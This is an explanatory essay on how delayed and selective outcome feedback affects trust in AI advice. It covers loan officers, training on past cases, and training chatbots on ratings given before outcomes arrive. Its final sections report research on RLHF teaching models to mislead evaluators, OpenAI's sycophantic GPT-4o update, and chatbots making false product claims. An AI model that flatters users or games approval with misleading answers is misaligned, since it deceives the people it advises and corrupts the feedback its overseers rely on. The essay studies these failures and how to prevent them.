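|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Refuse | Approve | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Approve | Refuse | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refuse | Refuse | 200 | Unknown | Unknown |

On the 700 approved loans, the officer was right 640 times (91%) and the AI 600 times (86%), so she appears to be the better judge. But when the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the 200 disagreements can show which is better. Outcomes are known for 100 of these, and she was right in 70 and the AI in the other 30.

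Let $x$ be the number of applicants in the third row who would have repaid. The AI was right in $30 + x$ of the disagreements and the officer in $170 - x$. If 90 would have repaid, the AI was right 120 times and the officer 80 times. If only 50 would have repaid, the figures are reversed. The AI was right more often than the officer if $x$ is more than 70, but the table doesn't show whether $x$ is that high. Waiting longer won't help, because these applicants' outcomes will never be observed.

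The officer's doubts about the AI's refusals are easier to correct than her doubts about its approvals. If she thinks it refuses too many people, she will approve some of them and find out whether they repay, though the lender may lose money. If she thinks it approves too many, she will refuse the loans and never find out whether the borrowers would have repaid. As in the hot stove effect, she then gets no evidence that could correct her distrust.

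Even the refusals whose outcomes she sees are not a fair sample, because she probably approved the applicants who looked safest to her. She overrode the AI on 100 of its 300 refusals, and 70 of those borrowers repaid. That makes the AI seem wrong about 70% of the people it turns down, but it could have been right about most of the other 200.

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled this problem mathematically for a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes work. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. She learns whether the machine was right only if she performs it. She updates her belief about the machine after each outcome she sees, but she always tries to make the best decision for the current patient, so she doesn't perform biopsies just to test the machine.

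Under some conditions, the supervisor in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* never makes up her mind about the machine and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely, however many cases she handles. She can also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't, so selective feedback doesn't always lead to under-trust. ESMT Berlin's account of the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, notes that a person who keeps overriding an algorithm isn't necessarily averse to algorithms. Her job may prevent her from learning whether she or the algorithm is better. These results are theoretical and assume that the outcomes the supervisor does see arrive before later decisions.

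### Advice that users can't check afterwards

Users sometimes can't tell whether advice was good even after following it. Economists call products like this credence goods, and *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, by Biermann, Horton and Walter, applies the idea to algorithms. A later version of the study, *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), describes an experiment in which people estimated the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the time allowed. After a first guess, people saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm sampled only the edges of the image, where there were fewer dots, so its estimates were much too low.

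Some participants saw an explanation of how the algorithm worked, some saw the correct number after each round, some got both and some got neither. Both the explanation and the correct numbers made people follow the algorithm less, but only the correct numbers improved their estimates. People who got neither had little chance to discover that the advice was biased. The study compared immediate feedback with none, so it doesn't show how well people would have learned from late feedback.

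In another part of the experiment, participants who received both explanations and correct answers also saw images with evenly spread dots, for which the algorithm was accurate. They gave its advice more weight on those images, so seeing bad advice had not made them reject the algorithm everywhere. Feedback can therefore teach people when to use an algorithm as well as whether to, if they can recognise the kind of case it handles badly.

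Sometimes users can check a piece of advice but can't use what they learn to choose the next adviser. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in a simulated market for AI systems. The 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could decide for themselves or delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons" in economics) about 15%. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct, but ten new systems then replaced the old ones.

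One group of participants had no information about the systems' quality, but they could learn roughly how common lemons were because the proportion stayed the same throughout. When three of the ten systems were lemons, delegating was usually better than people's own judgement, but participants overestimated the number of lemons and delegated too little. When nine were lemons, they underestimated the number and delegated too much. Their behaviour improved only slightly over the 30 decisions. A lending office faces a similar difficulty if its vendor replaces the model before the outcomes arrive.

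Showing people each system's test accuracy helped them avoid lemons, even though some lemons also scored well, but it did not significantly change how often they delegated. One group of 30 people had full information and could always identify a system that was right about 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or remained suspicious of AI. Outcomes could correct overconfidence, as they seem to have done for some of the students who predicted share prices, but they may do less to change a desire for control or suspicion of AI.

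## Practice on simulated and past cases

An office can avoid the wait by having its staff practise on past cases whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a loan officer works through 100 five-year loans that the bank granted six years ago. For each one, she reads the original application, decides whether she would approve it, sees the AI system's advice and makes a final decision. She then learns immediately whether the borrower repaid.

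The office can run the current version of the AI on these old applications, so the officer gets evidence about the system she will use rather than earlier versions. She also sees what happened to loans she would have refused.

### What people learn from practice

Practice shows people how good they are at the task themselves. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, asked 288 students in Osaka to forecast share prices 30 days ahead. Each student made a forecast, saw an algorithm's and then submitted a final forecast. The researchers told everyone the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for a good algorithm and 18.4% for a bad one.

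Some students started the main task straight away. Others first practised on ten price graphs and then saw their own errors, which averaged about 8%. Some of those who practised also saw the algorithm's errors on the same graphs. The table shows the students' average weight of advice (0 for ignoring the algorithm, 1 for adopting its forecast).

| | Good algorithm, any final forecast allowed | Bad algorithm, any final forecast allowed | Good algorithm, forced choice | Bad algorithm, forced choice |
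|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Practice, own errors shown | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Practice, own and algorithm's errors shown | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Without practice, students gave the two algorithms about the same weight when they could submit any number, although one had almost four times the error of the other. But they favoured the more accurate algorithm when they had to choose between its forecast and their own. After practice, they clearly favoured it in both tasks.

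Practice mostly made students rely less on the algorithm, apparently because they had expected to be worse at forecasting than they were. Relying less helped students with the bad algorithm, but they still relied on it too much. In the forced-choice task, those who had practised and seen only their own errors had an average error of 6.6% in their first forecasts and 7.8% in their final ones. Practice also reduced reliance on the good algorithm in this task, although that algorithm forecast better than the students did. Their final forecasts did not become significantly worse.

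The experiment compared practice with no practice and did not vary outcome delay. But the students received no feedback during the main task, so those who had practised were in much the same position as an officer who practises first and then waits for outcomes.

Practice with an AI can also change people's own judgements. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, asked 257 business students to rate the credit of 30 companies on a 20-point scale, in three sessions of ten companies spread over about two months. The students gave their own rating, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise. They saw only a summary of how well they had done, at the end of each session.

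Among the 122 students who saw only data about the company, first ratings moved closer to the AI's advice with experience. The other 135 also saw the company's rating from the previous year, and their first ratings seemed to move away from the advice. The second result is hard to interpret because the regression also includes large separate effects for each session. A later paper on six such studies, *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), reports that first ratings became more similar to the AI's advice over time.

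*The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, also reports that accuracy and dependence on the AI both increased over the sessions, and that full-time employees behaved much as students did. People still stayed too close to their first ratings, and in the 2022 data they chose to revise them in only about a third of cases.

Everyone in these studies saw their results after each session, so the improvement could have come from the feedback or from seeing the AI's advice 30 times. If officers start to think like the AI, their agreement with it becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

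### Choosing the practice cases

The forecasting and credit-rating experiments both used real historical data. Real cases are as difficult as the ones people handle on the job, and a fair sample of them shows how often the AI is right. But selective feedback affects a bank's old files too. They record repayment only for applicants the bank approved, so practice can't show whether the AI would be right to approve applicants the bank refused.

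The AI may also have learned from the same files. If so, it would do better on the practice cases than on new ones, and officers would learn to over-trust it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed a short course for AI users in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. To avoid this problem, they assumed that the AI had not trained on the cases they used to measure its performance.

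Invented cases can fill some of the gaps. A trainer can write an application that the bank would normally refuse, or one that triggers a rare failure. But the trainer also decides whether the invented borrower repays, so the case can show what a failure looks like but not how often it happens. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends giving clinicians simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, though it doesn't report a trial of them.

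The same review recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before they see the AI's. The forecasting and credit-rating experiments worked this way, and it is the surest way for people to learn how accurate their unaided judgments are. But people may cling to their first answer, as the business students did. Mozannar and colleagues' course instead shows the AI's output with the case. None of these experiments compared the two approaches.

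Correct answers may not be enough to teach people how confident to be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was of a type linked to cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 pictures, then practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then judged new pictures alone. Only the group whose AI gave cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between that group's stated probabilities and the true frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20.

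The other two groups saw the same AI give either near-certain probabilities or plain yes-or-no answers, and they remained as overconfident as before. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own judgement, not their trust in the AI, but overconfidence can lead people to rely too little on an AI that performs better than they do.

### Letting people see the AI fail

A warning that an AI can fail has much less effect than seeing it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for about half the students and caught all ten for the rest.

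In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had seen it miss faults in training, 18% overlooked this one, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 18% and 22%. The groups were small (18% is two people), but the first difference is too large to explain by chance.

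The second group had therefore learned almost as much from one real failure as the first group had from the training. Control room operators can discover such a failure within minutes. A loan officer may not discover the AI's first serious mistake for a year, so seeing failures in training could protect her for much longer.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. A lender that wants officers to catch both bad approvals and bad refusals should probably include both in the practice set.

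The timing of failures may matter too. In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* (Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues, 2022), 61 people rode in a simulated self-driving car for 35 minutes. The car stopped detecting the lane markings and zigzagged one minute after the start for some drivers and near the end for others.

Drivers who saw the early failure trusted the car more at the next measurement, but their trust then stopped growing, even though the car handled three more situations well. The other group's trust kept rising until the car zigzagged. A practice session that opens with a failure could therefore cause lasting under-trust. However, the drive ended soon after the late failure, leaving little time to see how long its effect would last. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affected users more than good experiences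 did.

A long run of correct advice carries the opposite risk. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that start contributed to these results. It may be safest to begin with a few correct cases and then mix in failures, but these experiments did not test that order.

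### When practice contains too many errors

An AI that is wrong in only 3% of cases gives people few errors to learn from. An officer who practises on 30 typical cases has a 40% chance of seeing no errors. Even in 100 cases, an AI that is right 97% of the time makes on average only seven fewer errors than one that is right 90% of the time.

A trainer might therefore raise the share of errors in the practice set to 30%. The officer will then see plenty of errors but may conclude that the AI is much worse than it is. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.8 that has the weight of 10 cases. If she counts practice cases as she would real ones, her belief after 100 of them will be 78/110, or 0.71. With a typical practice set it would be 105/110, or 0.95. The extra errors leave her belief further from the truth than no practice would. She won't see a real outcome for a year, and she will then need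 300 of them to bring her belief up to 0.90.

This under-trust could lead to more mistakes. If the officer is right 80% of the time without help, she will now prefer her own judgement to the AI's. In 1,000 cases she would make about 200 mistakes, whereas the AI would make 30.

The extra errors do help her learn which cases to doubt. Suppose that 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations concern applicants with irregular incomes, but only 10% of its correct ones do. In 1,000 cases, the numbers would be as follows.

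| | Practice set, 30% errors | Real work, 3% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular income, AI wrong | 240 | 24 |
| Irregular income, AI right | 70 | 97 |
| AI's error rate on irregular incomes | 77% | 20% |

On the practice cases, the officer does well if she overrules the AI whenever she sees an irregular income. In real work, the same rule would correct 24 errors and introduce 97 new ones, raising the total from 30 to 103. An officer who knows only that the AI is right 97% of the time makes the opposite mistake and over-trusts it on irregular incomes, where it is right only 80% of the time. The best policy would be to look more closely at the 121 applicants with irregular incomes, because they account for 24 of the 30 errors.

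A trainer can convert error rates from the practice set into real ones. If $q$ is the share of AI errors in practice and $e$ is the share in real work, then for any type of case

$$\text{real odds of an error} = \text{practice odds} \times \frac{e/(1-e)}{q/(1-q)}$$

With $q$ = 0.30 and $e$ = 0.03, the odds shrink by a factor of about 14. For irregular incomes, they fall from 3.4 to 1 in practice to about 0.25 to 1 in real work, which is the 20% probability in the table. This calculation works only if the practice set has the same kinds of errors, in the same proportions, as the AI makes in real work.

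Telling officers the true error rate may not fully solve the problem. Tse and colleagues told students that the bad algorithm's average error was 18.4%, but its error on the ten practice graphs happened to average only 10.1%. In the forced-choice task, students who saw this better record gave the algorithm a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.20 for those who had practised without seeing it. When students could submit any number, the better record made no difference. A trainer could use typical cases to show how often the AI fails and a separate, clearly labelled set of errors to show what its failures look like.

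### Lessons about where a model fails

Some researchers choose practice cases to teach people when to ignore an AI, which they call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people worked through selected examples and learned after each one how they and the AI had done. The researchers chose the examples using a model of how people learn, in which a person decides whether to rely on the AI by recalling the most similar example. But people don't always work out the general lesson for themselves. Mozannar and colleagues report that in their earlier onboarding work, only half of participants could accurately describe the kinds of case where the AI did well or badly.

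Their 2023 course therefore tells users explicitly when to rely on the AI. An algorithm first searches past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. An LLM then describes each group in words, such as driving on a clear highway at night. In each lesson, the user decides one case from the group with the AI's help and learns whether she and the AI were right. She then reads the description, sees how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and gets a recommendation to use the AI or ignore it. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

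Mozannar and colleagues tested the course on people who looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each condition. Those who took the course were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without it. A simpler version used different groups of cases and gave practice and feedback but no descriptions. People who took that version were right 80.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than no course. The descriptions may have added little, because the two versions differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the full course's gain was not just due to familiarity with the task.

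The course did not help people answer multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They scored 74.4% with the course and 75.0% without it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) suggests that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still not know the right answer. People without the AI got only 53% of these questions right, so better-calibrated trust might not have improved scores.

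Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people, before and after the lessons, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures. The study had no comparison group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from repetition. People also applied the lessons where they didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, their success at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12%.

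The paper proposes two measures of whether a type of failure is worth teaching:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{AI errors of this type}}{\text{all AI errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers on this type}}{\text{right answers on this type}}$$

In the lending example, irregular incomes have a coverage of 24/30, or 80%, but an error ratio of only 24/97, or 0.25. Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their tests, which means the AI is wrong at least one time in three. They note that a lower threshold may make sense when mistakes are serious. A lender that calculated the error ratio from the practice set would get 240/70, or 3.4, and greatly exaggerate the danger.

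### Whether practice carries over to real work

The main objection to practice is that its benefits may not transfer to the job. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency (monitoring an automated system too little) and that training can't prevent automation bias (the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny). Bahner and colleagues' results partly support these conclusions, since most of their students followed the wrong diagnosis whatever their training. But training made students much more likely to notice the first missed alarm, so it can reduce a specific kind of over-trust even if it can't eliminate automation bias.

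The review also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. An officer who practises in a quiet room may check the AI carefully there but stop on a busy day. Bahner and colleagues' simulation included two side tasks, so the benefit they found did not depend on undivided attention. However, they trained and tested students in the same simulator. The other experiments also tested people on tasks like those they had practised, not in their everyday work, where nobody has planted errors.

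Little is known about how long the benefits last. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same day, and the share-price experiment took about 45 minutes. The credit-rating studies lasted about two months, but participants received new feedback after every session, so these studies can't show how much of the benefit remains once feedback stops. An officer who practises in January and sees her first real outcome the following January might need several refreshers in between, but these experiments don't show how often she would need them.

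A new version of the AI can also make the lessons out of date. Stringham and colleagues tested several models on school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types of problem, and the later GPT-4o had one that high on only one type. If a user had learned warnings about all five types and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four of those types would no longer have met the threshold, and the user would probably have under-trusted the new model on them. An update could also introduce a failure that the old lessons don't cover.

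The office can update the practice set without waiting for new outcomes, because the old borrowers' repayment records don't change. It only has to run the new model on the same applications and see where it now fails. Software can help describe the new failures, but someone should check the descriptions. When Stringham and colleagues compared generated descriptions with types of failure they already knew, the method from Mozannar and colleagues' course scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for accuracy. The old applications also can't show how the new model will handle applicants unlike those of six years ago, so the office will need to add newer loans as their outcomes become known.

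## Rating AI advice after its simulated consequences

Delayed outcomes also affect AI training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, which people usually give before they know how the advice turned out. A loan officer might give a thumbs-up to a convincing recommendation a year before the borrower defaults. If the developer trains the next version on such ratings, the training will favour recommendations that look good when people rate them.

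The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, but human feedback still plays a central role, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

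### The gap between a rating and an outcome

A rating given before the outcome can be wrong by

$$\text{gap} = V_{\text{before}} - V_{\text{after}}$$

Here $V_{\text{before}}$ is how useful the rater expects the advice to be when she rates it, and $V_{\text{after}}$ is how useful it proves to be once she knows the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls $V_{\text{before}}$ the foresight value. It depends on the rater's beliefs, which the AI's answer can change.

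The gap can be larger for a false answer than for a true one, which matters because RLHF depends on comparisons between answers. A gap of the same size for every answer would do no harm. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), but none of the three on sale has it. They score usefulness as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys something unsuitable. If she buys a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1.

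| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Expected usefulness before the outcome | Usefulness after the outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A customer who rates these answers immediately will prefer the false one, and will prefer the true one only after the television arrives. Training on the immediate ratings would therefore make false claims more common.

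### Approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in human evaluators. They used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the training, evaluators judged 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output to be correct, although its true accuracy hardly improved. They accepted 65% of wrong answers in one version of the question task, up from 41%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%.

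These results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. They reran one of the three experimental setups with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters also work with limited information.

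The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about training in which raters can check the answers. It is more relevant to advice with late outcomes, because someone who rates a loan recommendation the day they receive it can't check it either. But harm isn't certain even when raters can't check. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

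Evidence from a released product avoids some of these problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. The update also included other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

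OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the launch, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. The trial had the same weakness as the training, since it measured whether people liked the answers rather than what happened when they acted on them. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

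Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and looked for ones that might give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average if the conversation showed that the user had already acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings were above average if users had adopted a false belief, probably because they hadn't noticed it was false.

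This evidence is observational and covers only people who chose to leave a rating. It suggests that a later rating is more accurate only if the person recognises that something has gone wrong. Immediate approval also doesn't directly determine how a finished chatbot behaves. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, a reward model that Anthropic trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither encouraged nor discouraged such responses overall.

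### Simulating the outcome before the rating

A developer could wait for real outcomes before collecting ratings, but training would take much longer and some people would suffer the consequences of bad advice. Liang and colleagues propose to simulate the outcomes instead. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. A customer asks the chatbot for advice and decides what to do.
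2. A simulator, which is itself an AI model, generates what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. A rater sees the conversation and the simulated outcome, and compares them with those from another chatbot.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, as in ordinary RLHF.

In the experiments, a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the simulator and the rater. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with people's in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and they matched the majority's in all ten.

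In the main task, a chatbot helped simulated customers shop for products such as televisions and laptops. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. After ordinary RLHF, a small model, Llama-2-7B, received an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average usefulness of its advice was −0.71, which is worse than if the customers had bought nothing. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of these customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs.

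When the raters saw simulated outcomes first, the same model scored 0.18 on usefulness and 0.41 on satisfaction. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

The researchers then tested two versions of a slightly larger model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. They randomly assigned each person to one version of the chatbot and gave them one shopping scenario with a fixed requirement. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

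| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the better chatbot.

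The study also found that people's first ratings were related to the true usefulness of the advice when the chatbot had been trained on simulated outcomes. It found no significant relationship for the other chatbot. Training on simulated outcomes may therefore make first impressions better evidence for users still waiting for outcomes, though it doesn't shorten their wait.

The human study compared ratings before and after an outcome but did not vary the delay. Each session took about five minutes, and participants shopped for an assigned requirement rather than something they wanted. No group used the chatbot from before either kind of training, so the large difference between the two versions could reflect harm from the immediate ratings as well as a benefit from the simulated outcomes.

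### How good the simulator has to be

A simulator can make many mistakes and still improve the training, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. A false claim about a television can then raise the customer's hopes without changing the simulated outcome.

Suppose the simulator is right about a product with probability $c$. In the television example, the false claim leads to a purchase, which the simulator scores as −1 with probability $c$ and as 1 otherwise. The average score is

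$$-c + (1-c) = 1 - 2c$$

If the simulator is right 75% of the time, the false claim scores −0.5 on average, while the honest answer scores 0. The honest answer scores higher as long as the simulator is right more than half the time, so random mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by using the same small model they were training to simulate the consequences. Usefulness fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

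A lending simulator could be accurate on average and still make the training worse. Suppose it predicts repayment correctly for 90% of applicants but is usually wrong about those with irregular incomes, because it expects too few of them to default. If the lending AI learned from the same data, it may also underestimate their defaults and recommend these loans. The simulated borrowers would then repay, the raters would approve of the advice, and the training would reinforce the mistake. The simulator has to be right more often than not for each type of case, and ratings can't correct the errors it shares with the lending AI.

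The small simulator's success doesn't show that this risk is minor. No document can settle whether a borrower will repay in three years the way a product's specification settles whether a television has 8K resolution. A lender could test the simulator on old loans, separately for each type of applicant, but not on applicants it had refused.

### What the simulation leaves out

A simulated outcome can be accurate but incomplete. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Both options had them, but option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes told her that only A met her requirement, so she bought it.

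The simulated outcome would show that A has adjustable racks, and she would be satisfied, but it would not show that she could have saved $180. The usefulness score for this purchase is 770/950, or 0.81, so the advice was not terrible, but her rating would give the developer no reason to correct it. This is selective feedback again, now in the training data. Liang and colleagues also tried giving raters full information about the outcome, which closed more of the gap between satisfaction and usefulness. For a loan, that would mean simulating the outcome of each possible decision.

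The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues consider an outcome that unfolds in steps, where each step's reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the simulation stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference in usefulness between two ways of advising can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

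With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total usefulness can't exceed 10. The estimated difference could be off by up to 3.1 if the simulation stops after 10 steps, but by only 0.05 if it stops after 50. This formula covers the error from stopping early and assumes the simulated steps are accurate. In practice, a longer simulation has more chances to go wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with several stages.

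### Other ways to handle early ratings

Developers could also keep the early ratings but tell the model how far to rely on them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach to each training example a description of how reliable its feedback is. When people later use the model, its instructions describe a highly reliable evaluator. They tested this with feedback that deliberately rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another. In both, the model behaved better than one trained directly on the same feedback. Developers could similarly label ratings given before the outcome as less reliable, although the experiments did not test late outcomes.

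Real conversations sometimes contain evidence of what happened. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on users' follow-up messages, without explicit ratings. If a customer writes back that the television doesn't have 8K resolution, the method can use her message to correct the model without a simulator. Messages unrelated to the earlier answer have almost no effect on the training. But the method can learn only from users who notice the problem before they return to the conversation, so it would probably miss a borrower's default a year later.

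## Faster notification and early substitutes for the outcome

A bank can record a borrower's default weeks before the officer who approved the loan hears about it. Outcome delay therefore has two parts, the time until the outcome exists and the time until the person who relied on the AI learns of it, and faster notification can shorten only the second.

Suppose a loan's outcome takes 200 working days to settle and another 50 to get from the collections department to the lending officer. Instant notification would cut her wait from 250 days to 200, and the office's backlog of unresolved cases from 12,500 to 10,000. No software could remove the 200 days the outcome takes to settle.

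Notification helps more where outcomes become clear quickly but nobody passes them on, as often happens in emergency medicine. A doctor's decision to send a patient home can turn out to be wrong within three days, but by then other staff are treating the patient. *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of more than 400 ambulance workers in Germany, found that a quarter never learned how the hospital treated their patients. Some of these delays have legal causes that software can't fix. The *FPHC Wellbeing Charter* notes that coroners may not release their findings until legal proceedings end.

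### How a notification system works

In *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, Strauss, Morgan and colleagues (2022) describe Linking Outcomes Of Patients (LOOP), a system they built at Johns Hopkins. The clinicians who used it made their decisions without AI, so its lessons apply to AI users only by analogy.

The system first has to link records of decisions to records of outcomes. LOOP takes a daily extract of the hospital's electronic records and labels what happened to each patient after they left the emergency department. A clinician and a data analyst checked the labels against patients' charts. A lender would have to link each loan account to the record of the original decision, including the AI's advice and the model version. Any gap in the links hides outcomes. If a patient goes to an unconnected hospital, for example, the system may wrongly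 treat the missing record as a good outcome.

The designers then choose which events to report. LOOP began with three: death in hospital, a move to a higher level of care within 24 hours, and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge. The team chose these because clinicians wanted to hear about them and hospitals record them reliably. Of 24 doctors surveyed, 14 also wanted to know when the final diagnosis differed from their own, but the first version didn't report this. Fewer than 30% wanted to hear about minor events such as a filled prescription.

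Letting users choose which cases to follow is simpler but can bias what they learn. In *Decreasing the Lag Between Result Availability and Decision-Making in the Emergency Department*, 78 clinicians in New York signed up for push notifications of test results and picked the patients and tests themselves. This may work well for urgent results, but Strauss and colleagues warn that clinicians who choose their own follow-up cases tend to pick those that already worried them, and so miss the outcomes that would surprise them.

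Next, the system has to send the news to whoever made the decision. LOOP uses timestamps and existing data fields to match patients to clinicians. In an office that uses AI, colleagues who rely on the same model could learn from the outcome too. How the news is delivered also matters, because busy people may not look for it. *Missed opportunities of feedback for emergency ambulance staff* (Wilson, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) used diaries kept by UK ambulance staff. They wanted to seek out feedback themselves in only 20% of the entries about feedback they lacked. LOOP's final version had no built-in reminders, so clinicians had to open it to see what had happened.

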